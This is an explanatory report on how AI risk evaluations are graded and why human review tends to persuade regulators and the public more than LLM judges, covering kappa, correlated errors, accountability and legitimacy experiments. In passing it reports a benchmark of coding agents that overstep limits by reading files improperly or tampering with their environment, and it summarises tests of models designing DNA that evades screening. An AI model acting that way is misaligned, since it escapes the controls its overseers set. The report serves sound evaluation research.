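# Why human judgments persuade audiences of AI risk evaluations more than automated grading

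## How AI risk findings are graded and who has to believe them

AI risk evaluations test whether an AI model could cause serious harm or help someone else cause it. A tester might ask a chatbot for help making a poison, or give a coding agent access to a mock company network and watch what it does. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and government institutes and outside firms run some too. One round can produce more text than any staff could read, so programs do much of the grading. An automated grader, or autograder, is any program that scores a model's output without a person reading it. Most are either LLM judges (large language models that score another model's output against written criteria) or classifiers (models trained to attach a fixed label, such as safe or unsafe).

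Regulators, developers and the public are commonly thought to give more credit to a finding once people have reviewed it. Whether the finding deserves that credit depends on what the reviewers did, which the word "reviewed" doesn't specify.

### From a prompt to a published risk

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests and safety findings. For one finding, Anthropic sent the model single requests that were harmful or clearly broke its usage policy, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Each answer was then graded on whether it had helped with the harm in question.

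Human and automated graders both work from a rubric, a set of written criteria for each possible score. Anthropic describes its grading here as deliberately conservative. In one case, the model declined to give a dose for injecting a drug but explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Many such answers discouraged drug use, but graders still flagged them for the procedural detail. Some would have passed under a more lenient rubric, making the same model look safer.

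Overall, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of the requests, or about 53 failures per 1,000. Claude Opus 5, the previous release, scored 96.34%. Both results are for the models without added instructions. With the standing instructions from Anthropic's consumer app, Fable 5.1 scored 99.53%, or about five failures per 1,000.

How scores are combined matters as much as the rubric. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, recommends averages for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk. If a model answers the same dangerous question ten times and gives real help once, it is 90% harmless on average, but its worst case is a failure. Refusals raise a similar problem in tests of what a model *can* do. *GPT 6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes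 Next*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage saying that OpenAI counts refusals as successes in some dangerous-capability tests to get a cautious upper bound. The post suggests that a few of the model's large jumps may have come from this adjustment.

Then someone has to turn the score into a statement about risk. For the harmful requests, Anthropic's statement follows closely from the numbers: the model gave undesirable responses "somewhat more often than recent Claude models". Other results take more interpretation. In a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its danger thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the evaluation appeared saturated, meaning that models now score too high on it for it to show whether they are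 below the threshold.

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. Lawmakers use them too. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EU's AI Act already uses benchmark performance to classify risk. These readers get a rate and a few paragraphs of interpretation. Most of the model's answers behind the rate stay with the developer, so readers have to decide how far to trust whoever graded those answers.

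### Four jobs behind the words "human-reviewed"

If a test yields 10,000 answers and a report calls the results "human-reviewed," that label could be true in at least four ways.

People may have read and scored every answer, even if there were 10,000. This is slow, so testers mostly reserve it for small sets of long, difficult work. Anthropic did it in an exercise where five teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in using language models, wrote plans to protect a crop from an engineered pathogen. The same independent domain experts graded every team's plan.

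People may instead have checked only a sample of the automated grades. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the answers and human annotators reviewed 5% of them. At that rate, people would review 500 of every 10,000 answers, and trusting the other 9,500 labels would mean assuming that the grader is equally accurate on answers nobody checked. If one answer in twenty is unsafe, the 500 would include only about 25 unsafe ones, which is little evidence of how often the grader misses them. *IndicSafe* also reports weaker agreement on tricky or ambiguous prompts than on plainly harmful instructions, so a good overall figure may come largely from the easy cases.

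An overall expert opinion is looser than either. Anthropic's policy experts read transcripts in each area and judged Mythos 5.1 comparable to its predecessor, Mythos 5, in most of them. They also noticed things a rate would not reveal, such as that the model was slightly more willing to voice an extremist persona when the request was framed as an academic exercise. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gave no rate for long conversations about disordered eating and relied on its experts' qualitative review. Expert opinion also decides the largest questions, such as whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card for the following model, called marginal judgments about those thresholds "a function of vibes". He added that they lead to good decisions most of the time, though he rejected one decision in that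 card.

Finally, a manager or a committee signs off on the report and lets the release go ahead, perhaps after reading a summary but no transcripts. Signing off establishes who is responsible, but it makes the grading more accurate only if the signer finds a mistake and sends the work back. A reviewer can also be an AI model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models together, has a section on review before a model goes into internal use and another on Claude's own review of the risk assessment.

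People also take part in evaluations as test subjects rather than graders. An uplift trial, for example, measures how much a model improves people's ability to do a task. In the simplest design, some participants use the model and others use only internet search, graders score both groups' work, and the difference in scores is the uplift. An automated grader could do that scoring, so a "human trial" might involve no human grading.

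Reports can blur this line, because testers often ask participants for their opinions too. In the crop exercise, seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise could not check this testimony, because every team had the model. It compared plant specialists with general microbiologists, and the graders could not reliably tell the two groups apart. In a later exercise with Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, most participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model, while the graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days. Both may be right, but only the graders were assessing finished work from outside.

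### Measuring agreement: Cohen's kappa

Anyone who validates a sample needs a figure for how well the program matches the people. The obvious one is raw agreement, the share of answers to which both give the same label. When unsafe answers are rare, raw agreement flatters almost any grader, because two graders who mostly say "safe" will mostly coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

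Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, which *AdversaBench* (2026) describes as the agreement if both graders voted independently at their own usual rates. For two labels, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives Pₑ = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), where p and q are the shares that each grader marks unsafe. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

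In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, a person marks 50 as unsafe and an automated grader also marks 50, but only 25 answers are on both lists. Each marks 25 that the other doesn't, and both call the remaining 925 safe. Judged by the person's labels, the grader missed half of the unsafe answers, even though the two agree on 25 + 925 = 950 answers, a raw agreement of 95%. Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.045 / 0.095, or about 0.47.

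Two other imaginary graders, checked against the same person, show what kappa catches and what it lets through.

| Grader | Marked unsafe | Shared with the person's 50 | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Unsafe answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 50 | 25 | 95% | 90.5% | 0.47 | 25 |
| Calls everything safe | 0 | 0 | 95% | 95% | 0 | 50 |
| Flags generously | 145 | 50 | 90.5% | 82% | 0.47 | 0 |

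The grader that calls everything safe has the same raw agreement as the one in the example, but its kappa is zero, as it should be. However, the generous grader, which finds every unsafe answer but raises 95 false alarms, has the same kappa as the grader that misses half of the unsafe answers. This is because kappa gives misses and false alarms equal weight. In a safety test a miss is usually far worse, so a reader who knows only the kappa still lacks the most important figure, the share of unsafe answers the grader missed.

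Agreement is also hard to measure when violations are very rare. If the person and the grader each mark five answers in 1,000 unsafe, but no answer is marked by both, raw agreement is 99% and kappa falls just below zero. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of coding agents that overstep their limits, reports this pattern. One LLM judge had a kappa of 0.85 on improper file reading but about zero on tampering with the system environment, which the agents hardly ever did. The paper attributes its below-zero scores largely to how kappa is calculated when labels are rare. That explanation is fair, but if a judge finds none of five violations, the sample gives no evidence that it can find any. It would be better to check the judge on a sample with more violations.

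Researchers disagree about whether kappa suits lopsided labels. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026), a study of chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis, uses kappa because it copes well with them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside kappa because lopsided labels can make kappa misleading. Both positions have merit, since kappa exposes a grader that labels every response "safe" but becomes erratic when almost no responses are unsafe. Researchers also use different adjectives for similar kappa values. The psychosis study calls a kappa of 0.68 substantial, while the scale in *AdversaBench* classes anything from 0.6 to 0.8 as moderate. Such adjectives are best ignored when reading the measured agreement rates for safety graders that appear later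 in this report.

### Why people set the standard, and how they can be wrong

All of these calculations treat the person's labels as the standard to match. The reason is practical, since no simple program can determine whether an answer "facilitates harm." That depends on what the answer means and what a reader could do with it. People wrote the policy and the rubric, so people seem the natural judges of whether an answer falls under them. Official guidance also recommends checking automated scores against human judgments.

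Kappa doesn't measure whether the person is right, however. It comes out the same if the two graders swap places. Suppose a more careful reader rechecks the flagged answers and finds that all 50 of the person's were unsafe, along with 15 of the 25 that only the automated grader flagged. Of these 65 unsafe answers, the person caught 50 and the grader 40, and the first comparison had counted 15 of the grader's correct catches as errors. Using both lists together would have caught all 65, with ten false alarms. The value of human review in this sense is its accuracy gain, or how much it reduces grading error, and measuring it requires a better reference than the reviewer's own opinion.

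Salaudeen and colleagues describe criterion validity as whether a test agrees with a known, validated standard, and they warn that the standard itself may be a poor choice. This concern applies to expert judgment, because experts can disagree. When Anthropic asked chemistry specialists to rate how much Mythos 5.1 helped with weapons scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 4, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and another gave it 0. Each specialist rated scenarios developed in their own sessions, so differences between the scenarios may explain some of the spread. Still, an automated grader tuned to match one of these specialists would contradict another.

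The psychosis study used a panel's consensus, which evens out individual quirks but keeps any mistake the panel shares. For some questions, no reader's label is the right standard. In one Anthropic test, models design DNA fragments that should get past gene-synthesis companies' screening and assemble into a virus. Anthropic warns that the automatic scoring may reject designs that would work and pass some that would not. A virologist could probably do better, but would still be predicting whether a fragment works, which is a fact about biology.

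### Accuracy, credibility and legitimacy

Human review can therefore improve a finding, its reception, or both. Accuracy is how closely the finding matches the facts, here the number of answers that really were unsafe. Credibility is how much an audience believes the finding. Perceived legitimacy is how far people accept that a body or process is entitled to decide, even when they dislike the result.

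A risk finding can become more accurate without becoming more credible, or more credible without becoming more accurate. Suppose a developer reports that 3% of a model's answers are unsafe, when the true figure is 5%. Its engineers fix the rubric, the grader catches the answers it had missed, and the internal figure rises to 5%. If nobody outside hears of the fix, the developer's credibility doesn't change. Now suppose the developer instead keeps the 3% figure and adds that a panel of experts reviewed the results, though the panel saw only a summary and changed nothing. Readers who doubted the figure now believe it, even though it is still wrong.

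Or suppose a regulator appoints that panel instead, publishes how it chose the members and lets critics appeal. The figure is still 3%, and the sceptics still think it is too low. But more of them now accept the panel's authority to rule on the release, and they will abide by its decision even though they do not believe the figure behind it.

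## Arguments for giving human judgments more weight

Two common arguments for human grading concern accuracy. People make different mistakes from models, and experts notice faults that are not in any rubric. Three others concern acceptance. People may be entitled to decide what counts as harm, a named person can be held accountable for a verdict, and an official who defers to a machine may look unskilled.

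### Different mistakes

A model that grades another model may share its blind spots, because developers train language models on similar text by similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) marked models' multiple-choice answers against a judge model's own answers instead of the answer key. The judge gave credit for a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, versus a third by chance.

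Bayes' rule gives the increase in confidence from a second grader's verdict. Suppose an answer is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and a grader that is right 90% of the time on either kind calls it unsafe. That verdict is nine times as likely if the answer really is unsafe (0.9 against 0.1), so the odds go from 1:1 to 9:1, which is 90% confidence. A second "unsafe" verdict, from a grader just as accurate and with unrelated errors, multiplies the odds by nine again, to 81:1, or 98.8% confidence. If the second grader merely copies the first, its verdict adds no information and confidence stays at 90%.

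Real graders fall somewhere in between. Take two graders with the same error rate e, whose errors have a correlation of ρ (0 when the errors are unrelated, 1 when the graders always err together). The share of answers on which both are wrong is

e² + ρe(1 − e)

and the share on which both are right is (1 − e)² + ρe(1 − e). If errors follow the same pattern on safe and unsafe answers, the confidence that two matching verdicts deserve is the second share divided by the sum of the two.

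Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured the correlation on safety-related questions. They put 3,957 of them to two models, Sonnet and Gemini, and to panels of three people drawn from 416 crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online). The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60. Between a model and a human panel it was 0.41. With those figures, the 90%-accurate graders of the example come out like this:

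| Second grader | Error correlation with the first | Confidence when both say "unsafe" | Share of the first grader's mistakes it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 0 | 98.8% | 90% |
| Human panel | 0.41 | 94.8% | 53% |
| Another model | 0.60 | 93.1% | 36% |
| A copy | 1 | 90% | 0% |

When the graders agree, the human panel is barely more reassuring than another model. The last column shows a stronger reason to use people, who contradict about half of the first grader's mistakes, while the second model contradicts about a third. These figures are illustrative, because Shi and colleagues chose questions that models find hard, and graders who are right 90% of the time might share more or fewer of their errors.

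Even a person who is right only 60% of the time could raise confidence to 93.1%, as much as the second model does with 90% accuracy, if their errors really were unrelated to the first grader's. Switching to another company's model doesn't help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on pairs of responses from a safety dataset and found an average error correlation of 0.60. By their formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), the three judges provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

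However, people who train on one rubric also share errors. If the rubric treats any procedural detail as help with a harm, every trained rater will flag the advice on safer injection, whether or not it deserves a flag. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same formula to a language-comprehension task and two related ones. Nine LLM judges were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, and ten people to 4.0 to 5.8. The people did better but still lost about half their votes. Even the human figure may be too high, because Kohli estimated it from pooled labels instead of following individual raters. The majority of those same labels also served as the answer key, so a mistake that most people made would not have been counted.

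People and models also share errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, a 2026 paper on forecasting, found that human and model errors were positively correlated, and that telling the model to argue against the human view did not reliably change this. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reports that human decisions tend to resemble other human decisions more than machine decisions. This is an equally good reason to have either a person or a program check the other.

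The argument supports using a second grader that differs from the first, which could be another program. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones (models anyone can download) on a general set of response pairs. The small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, yet adding five of them to a panel of six leading models raised the majority vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%.

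Independence also doesn't show whether to believe the person or the program when they disagree. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, the human panel was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, while the reverse was true on 15.5%, so always siding with the people would have been less accurate than always siding with Sonnet. People did relatively well on deception and badly on bias. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found even less room for human corrections, with people right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions. Shi and colleagues also tried many rules for choosing between the human answer and the model's, based mostly on how confident each was. Across 260 set-ups, even the best rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone.

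When a human reviewer disagrees with an automated grader, the disagreement helps identify answers that deserve a closer look. For this to work, the reviewer should reach a verdict before seeing the grader's. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, human accuracy was 36.7% unaided and 20.6% among raters who had seen Sonnet's candidate answers. The best evidence for human review on these grounds would be a blind comparison in which people disagree with more of a grader's mistaken verdicts than a second model does, without raising so many false alarms that closer review becomes impractical.

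### Faults that no rubric lists

A rubric can list only the failures its writers thought of, and a new model may fail in a new way. By reading transcripts, Anthropic's policy experts noticed that a model would readily voice an extremist persona. Experienced readers often sense that something is wrong before they can state a rule for it.

Researchers who study prediction use the term "broken leg" cases for the clearest instances of a person knowing a relevant fact that a formula leaves out. The term comes from an example by the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight. An observer who knows that the man broke his leg this morning is right to ignore the prediction.

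Meehl also collected the evidence against trusting such observers too far. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* recounts that his 1954 book reviewed twenty studies of forecasting tasks, including academic performance and parole violations, in which simple statistical rules matched or beat skilled people. Clinical psychologists reacted with hostility, but later work mostly supported him. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a survey across psychology, medicine, forensics and finance put the rules' advantage at d = 0.12, or roughly an eighth of a standard deviation. That advantage is small but consistent, and a simple rule costs much less to use than an expert. One example of expert error is doctors' estimates of how long patients in palliative cancer care will live, which are mostly inaccurate and tend to be too optimistic,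 according to *Creation of clinical algorithms for decision-making in oncology*.

Expert judgments can be inconsistent. Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *(De)Noise*, cite a study in which pathologists assessed the same biopsy twice, and the correlation between their two assessments was only 0.61. A fixed formula gives the same result both times, so statisticians sometimes fit one to an expert's past judgments and use it in place of the expert, hoping to keep the expert's knowledge without the inconsistency. In the studies that *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* compiles, such formulas did better than nuclear-medicine physicians assessing heart disease but worse than clinicians estimating IQ from inkblot tests. An automated grader tuned to match an expert panel resembles these formulas, so it could turn out better or worse than the experts it imitates.

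Mechanical decision-making has gained rather little acceptance among practitioners, despite seventy years of evidence on its accuracy. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* observes that many of them do not feel that their decisions are suboptimal, and that misunderstandings of the method can make it seem dehumanizing.

It is less clear than it seems how much of this record applies to AI risk evaluations. Meehl compared how well people and formulas combined the same cues. Noticing a cue that nobody had listed is a different skill, and several researchers in this field think humans should choose the variables and models should add them up. The record is therefore strong evidence against relying on an expert to judge from a set of test results that a model is below a danger threshold, but much weaker evidence against relying on one to read transcripts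 for new kinds of failure. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* also notes that simple heuristics modelled on human judgment have sometimes beaten statistical models even at combining cues.

An LLM judge is also a poor substitute for Meehl's formulas. Statisticians fitted those to known outcomes, such as whether a prisoner broke parole, and nobody has a comparable set of AI-assisted catastrophes. *Interest of a Joint Use of Two Diagnostic Tools of Burnout* describes Grove and colleagues' meta-analysis of 136 studies, which defined mechanical prediction as fully reproducible and free of expert interpretation. An LLM judge reads prose and forms an overall impression, much as a clinician does, and that impression may change from one run to the next, so its reliability has to be tested separately.

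Apparent tacit knowledge can also be mere habit. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave several automated graders identical written criteria for essays, dialogues and chatbot replies. On all seven sets with graded scales, the graders agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On six of them, most graders also scored the work lower than people had. The graders may share a blind spot, or the human raters may have followed conventions that nobody wrote into the criteria. Such conventions might reflect hard-won knowledge or just leniency.

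*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) gives the right test, which is that the algorithm should be wrong more often than right in the cases where a person overrules it. If an expert overrules an automated grader on 40 of 1,000 answers and is right on 25, the review removes 25 errors and introduces 15. If the expert is right on only 15, the results contain ten more errors than they would have without review. Once an expert finds a real fault and can describe it, the developer can add it to the rubric and have the program check every transcript for it, which no expert has time to do.

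### Who may decide what counts as harm

A grader can apply a rubric perfectly while people still disagree about whether the rubric is right. For example, whether safer-injection advice counts as harmful depends on how one weighs the safety of people who already inject drugs against the risk of encouraging others. A better reference cannot settle that, and until someone decides how to weigh the two, there is no standard for judging whether the grade is accurate. Xu and colleagues argue that judgments about whether a model's behaviour fits human intentions need human grounding, particularly in unfamiliar situations where an AI cannot reliably determine what people want.

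According to the argument from standing, the people who will live with a risk would still have a complaint if nobody asked them about it, even if a model could predict their answers exactly. Similarly, a court cannot convict someone on a forecast of the jury's verdict, however accurate.

But when raters disagree, someone has to decide whose values count. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point out that variation between raters can carry valuable information about their moral and political stances, experience and background knowledge. In other settings it is noise. A majority label discards both kinds of variation. If six out of ten raters call an answer unsafe, the label is "unsafe" and doesn't show that four disagreed. Kohli, who had 100 human labels for each question, warns that on contested questions the majority label may only be the most popular preference.

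It is also odd to treat graders as representatives of the public. They are often a developer's own staff, its contractors, or crowd workers such as those whom Shi and colleagues paid $15 for an hour-long session. Nobody elected them, and an expert in chemistry has no special authority over how much chemical risk the public should bear. Legitimacy can also be a reason to prefer automated grading. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues note that research on organizations treats consistency as part of procedural justice, and a developer could fairly object if its model's answer failed when the same answer from a rival's model passed.

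Instead of judging each case, people could use their authority to make value judgments once, when they write the rubric, and let a program apply it. This works well when they can state their values before seeing the cases, as when legislatures set a speed limit and let cameras enforce it. It works less well for AI evaluations, where the hard cases are often ones the rubric's writers never imagined, and deciding them requires a new value judgment.

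If human judgments persuade an audience because of the judges' standing, then it should matter who the judges are. The audience should accept a verdict more readily from a panel that represents the people at risk than from a few of the developer's employees, even after learning that a program is as accurate as either group. If the audience accepts a verdict from any human equally readily, it is responding to something other than standing.

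### Someone to answer for the verdict

A regulator can summon a named reviewer, ask why a dangerous answer passed, and penalize carelessness. This accountability may make the reviewer more careful, which would also improve accuracy. But it appeals mainly to people who have to live with a decision they dislike, because they can demand reasons from someone who could have decided otherwise. An LLM judge can also explain its verdict, but it faces no penalty if the explanation is bad.

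A grading program can be checked in ways that no person would tolerate. Anyone who has the program can rerun it on the same 10,000 answers, alter one word in each and count how many grades change, or add a thousand answers whose correct labels are already known. Repeating such checks on a person is harder, because people remember, get tired and change their minds. In one study that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite, experts' estimates of the time needed for the same software task varied by 71% between occasions. An expert's account of an old decision may also reflect hindsight more than what the expert was thinking at the time.

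This reply applies only to "anyone who has it", and outsiders seldom have the developer's grader, its exact rubric and the transcripts, all of which they need to repeat the grading. Even researchers with paid access have trouble. Rao and Callison-Burch had to call the LLM judges by undated names, so a company could replace the model behind a name without notice. One judge's only available randomness setting let its verdicts vary between runs. A program is easier to audit than a person if a regulator can hold, freeze and test it, but a program that stays on the developer's servers may be harder to audit than a reviewer who will attend a hearing.

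A person can be accountable for an evaluation without doing the grading. The head of a laboratory answers for the results of its machines without repeating each measurement by hand, and an engineer could likewise answer for an automated grader's rubric, its validation sample and the decision to rely on it. The argument from accountability therefore supports naming a person responsible for the evaluation. Supporting human grading in particular would require evidence that audiences trust a named reviewer more than an anonymous panel, and also more than a program with a named person responsible for it. Experiments that attribute the same verdict to different sources can test part of this.

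### The reputation of the person who decides

*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) uses an economic model to work out a side effect of being answerable. A worker has to forecast which of two outcomes will occur. The worker is equally likely to be high-skilled or low-skilled, and only the worker knows which. The worker has a private hunch, and both the worker and the manager can see an algorithm's forecast. The algorithm is more accurate than a low-skilled worker's hunch but less accurate than a high-skilled worker's. After the worker reports a forecast, the manager learns the outcome and revises an opinion of the worker's skill. The worker cares only about the manager's opinion.

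The firm would like low-skilled workers to follow the algorithm and high-skilled workers to trust their own judgment. This arrangement cannot last, because if only high-skilled workers ever contradicted the algorithm, doing so would prove skill and every worker would want to do it. So low-skilled workers must sometimes override the algorithm even when their information favors following it. They do this just often enough that the credit for looking independent balances the greater risk of being wrong.

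In Weitzner's model, everyone is rational and nobody dislikes machines. In the numerical example, low-skilled workers' hunches are right 55% of the time, high-skilled workers' hunches 62%, and the algorithm 60%. When a low-skilled worker's hunch conflicts with the algorithm, the worker follows the algorithm only about 1.5% of the time. The workers' forecasts are right 58.5% of the time on average, compared with 60% for the algorithm alone and 61% under the firm's preferred arrangement.

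Weitzner considers this consistent with a study of bail decisions in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. The study is weak support, because ordinary mistakes would produce the same pattern.

The model is about workers and managers, but it extends easily to officials. An agency that always passes on a developer's automated score will struggle to explain why it employs experts. If it asks for human review, or overrules the score in a few visible cases, it shows that it has judgment of its own. Weitzner thinks the problem is serious when decisions are consequential and too infrequent for anyone to learn quickly who decides well, and release decisions meet both conditions.

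Weitzner's manager always learns the outcome, whereas if an agency blocks an AI model, nobody finds out whether it would have caused harm. An official who overrules a reassuring score therefore runs little risk of being proved wrong, while one who overrules an alarming score could face ruin if the AI model then causes harm. Concern for their reputations would then push officials towards human judgment mainly when it is the more cautious option, and towards automated grading when its score is alarming. This prediction goes beyond what Weitzner derives, but researchers could check it against the record of actual decisions.

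This argument explains why an official might rationally want a human verdict even when the program is better, but unlike the other arguments, it gives an audience no reason to believe that verdict. Each of Weitzner's remedies has a drawback. If only the worker can see the algorithm's forecast, the worker can follow it without embarrassment, but the firm learns less about who is skilled. If pay doesn't depend on performance, workers are no longer tempted to override the algorithm, but the job may then attract mainly low-skilled applicants. Making workers commit to a forecast before they see the algorithm's, the blind review needed for independence, keeps them honest but deprives low-skilled workers of the better forecast.

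The first remedy can also be used to test why officials overrule an automated grader. Researchers could give the same officials the same grader, but let their superiors see its scores in only half of the cases. If the officials overrule it more often when their superiors can see the scores, reputation is part of the reason. If the rate stays the same, they probably just doubt the grader.

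## Experiments that vary only who is said to have judged

The simplest test of whether human judgment persuades more than automated grading would show two groups of regulators the same AI risk finding, for example that a model gave harmful help on 53 of 1,000 requests. One group would read that domain experts had graded the answers, and the other that an LLM judge had. Because the text would otherwise be identical, only the attribution could explain a difference in how much the groups believed the figure.

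Nobody appears to have published such an attribution experiment on AI risk findings. The closest study is *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), in which users of an evaluation tool reported how much they trusted an LLM judge that scored answers one at a time and one that picked the better of two. Their trust in the two did not differ significantly. Both judges were machines, so the result can't show how much users would have trusted a human grader.

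The evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from experiments on social media moderation, health advice, online arguments and programming lessons, and most participants were members of the public.

### Contractors, algorithms, expert panels and juries

Content moderation is the closest of these settings to safety grading, because a moderator also decides whether a piece of text breaks a written policy. For *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) recruited 93 US Facebook users through an online marketplace for small jobs. Each participant saw four decisions to remove a post or leave it up, each with a brief description attributing it to a different judge: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of ordinary users.

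The researchers drew the posts at random from a set of nine, picked each outcome at random and then attached a process, so none of the processes had actually decided anything. To find divisive posts, they had asked 56 other people which of 58 candidates should be taken down, and kept mostly those that split opinion most evenly. Because every participant rated all four processes (a within-subjects design), differences between generally trusting and generally suspicious people largely cancel out.

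After each decision, participants answered five questions about the process on a five-point scale: whether they were satisfied with how it had handled the post, whether it could be trusted, whether it could be fair and impartial, whether Facebook should keep using it, and whether it should have the authority to decide. The measure of perceived legitimacy was the sum of the answers, which has a range of 20 points.

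| Comparison | Difference in points | Standard error | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel above algorithm | 1.81 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Expert panel above jury | 1.68 | 0.61 | Yes |
| Expert panel above contractor | 1.02 | 0.60 | No |
| Contractor above algorithm | 0.78 | 0.60 | No |
| Contractor above jury | 0.66 | 0.60 | No |
| Jury above algorithm | 0.13 | 0.62 | No |

Expert panels outscored algorithms by about 9% of the scale. Ordinary paid reviewers had no reliable lead over algorithms, but the study was too small to rule one out. With a standard error of 0.60, the data are consistent with anything from a slight lead for the algorithms to a lead of about two points for the paid reviewers, as large as the experts' lead.

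Participants' explanations suggest why a human reviewer might not impress them. When Pan and colleagues asked which of four processes was the least impartial, 46% named the contractor and only 13% the algorithm. A quarter of participants thought contractors would carry out the platform's agenda, and many worried about the biases of a person deciding alone. The algorithm was named the most impartial by 51%, but 34% named it the least trustworthy, nearly as many as named the contractor (35%). Critics of the algorithm mostly said it could not follow context and nuance, or that it performed badly.

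Human judges, then, had little advantage without expertise. Half of the participants who trusted the experts most cited the experts' training and knowledge, while few of those who thought the experts the most impartial cited their independence from Facebook. Many participants preferred a group to a lone decider, which might also have helped the expert panel, but the jury was a group too and did no better than the algorithm.

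The jury's poor result counts against the argument from standing, that a verdict should be more acceptable when it comes from the people who have to live with it. The researchers had predicted that juries would do better than experts, but 30% of participants worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26% that nobody would vet them properly. But participants read only a short description of randomly chosen Facebook users, and a citizens' panel that heard evidence and published its reasons might do better.

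Whether participants liked the decision mattered more than any of these differences. Each step on a five-point scale of agreement with the outcome added 1.87 points of legitimacy, slightly more than replacing the algorithm with an expert panel did. Moving from strong disagreement to strong agreement added about 7.4 points. By those figures, participants would rate an expert panel's decision they strongly opposed five to six points lower than an algorithm's decision they strongly supported.

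Pan and colleagues found that the experts' lead in perceived legitimacy was about the same whatever participants thought of the outcome. It was no larger among people who disliked the result, for whom legitimacy is most useful. If that carries over to AI, attributing a finding that a model is safe to experts will not win over many of the model's critics, and the developer will welcome the same finding from a program. Agreement may matter less for AI risk findings, though, because few readers have an opinion on whether a model can design a DNA fragment, while most have firm opinions about divisive Facebook posts.

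### Two opposite findings and when each holds

Psychologists and economists studied trust in machine judgment before LLM judges existed, and two papers with opposing titles gave the field its terms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) is subtitled "People erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err". In Logg and colleagues' response, *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), people followed identical advice more readily when they believed it came from an algorithm. Both patterns recur in later work, according to the literature review in Protte and Mir Djawadi's *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025). People often expect near-perfect performance from algorithms, and they lose trust in an algorithm after a mistake faster than they would in a person.

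The two findings are compatible, since the aversion Dietvorst found appears after people see the algorithm make mistakes. This could penalize careful evaluators, because a developer that publishes how many unsafe answers its automated grader missed shows readers the grader's mistakes. The experts whose labels served as the standard have no published error rate, so they may keep their credibility even if they made as many mistakes.

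*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, statistically pooled 442 effects from 163 earlier studies with 82,078 participants to explain when people prefer AI and when they avoid it. Under its capability–personalization framework, people prefer AI only when they see it as more capable than humans at the task and think the task doesn't require attention to an individual's particular needs.

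MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, an article about the meta-analysis, reports that people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or dating a painting, which meet both conditions. They are reluctant to let it diagnose skin cancer, even where it matches or beats doctors, because they want a diagnosis to take account of them personally. Running an experiment with human participants needs little personalization, but it fails the other condition because AI has not yet proved competent at it.

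The meta-analysis reports its effects as Cohen's d, the gap between the average responses to the AI and to the human, measured in standard deviations. When both conditions held, d was 0.27 in favour of the AI. Otherwise it was 0.50 in favour of the human. If responses follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.50 means that a random person rating the human gives a higher score than a random person rating the AI about 64% of the time.

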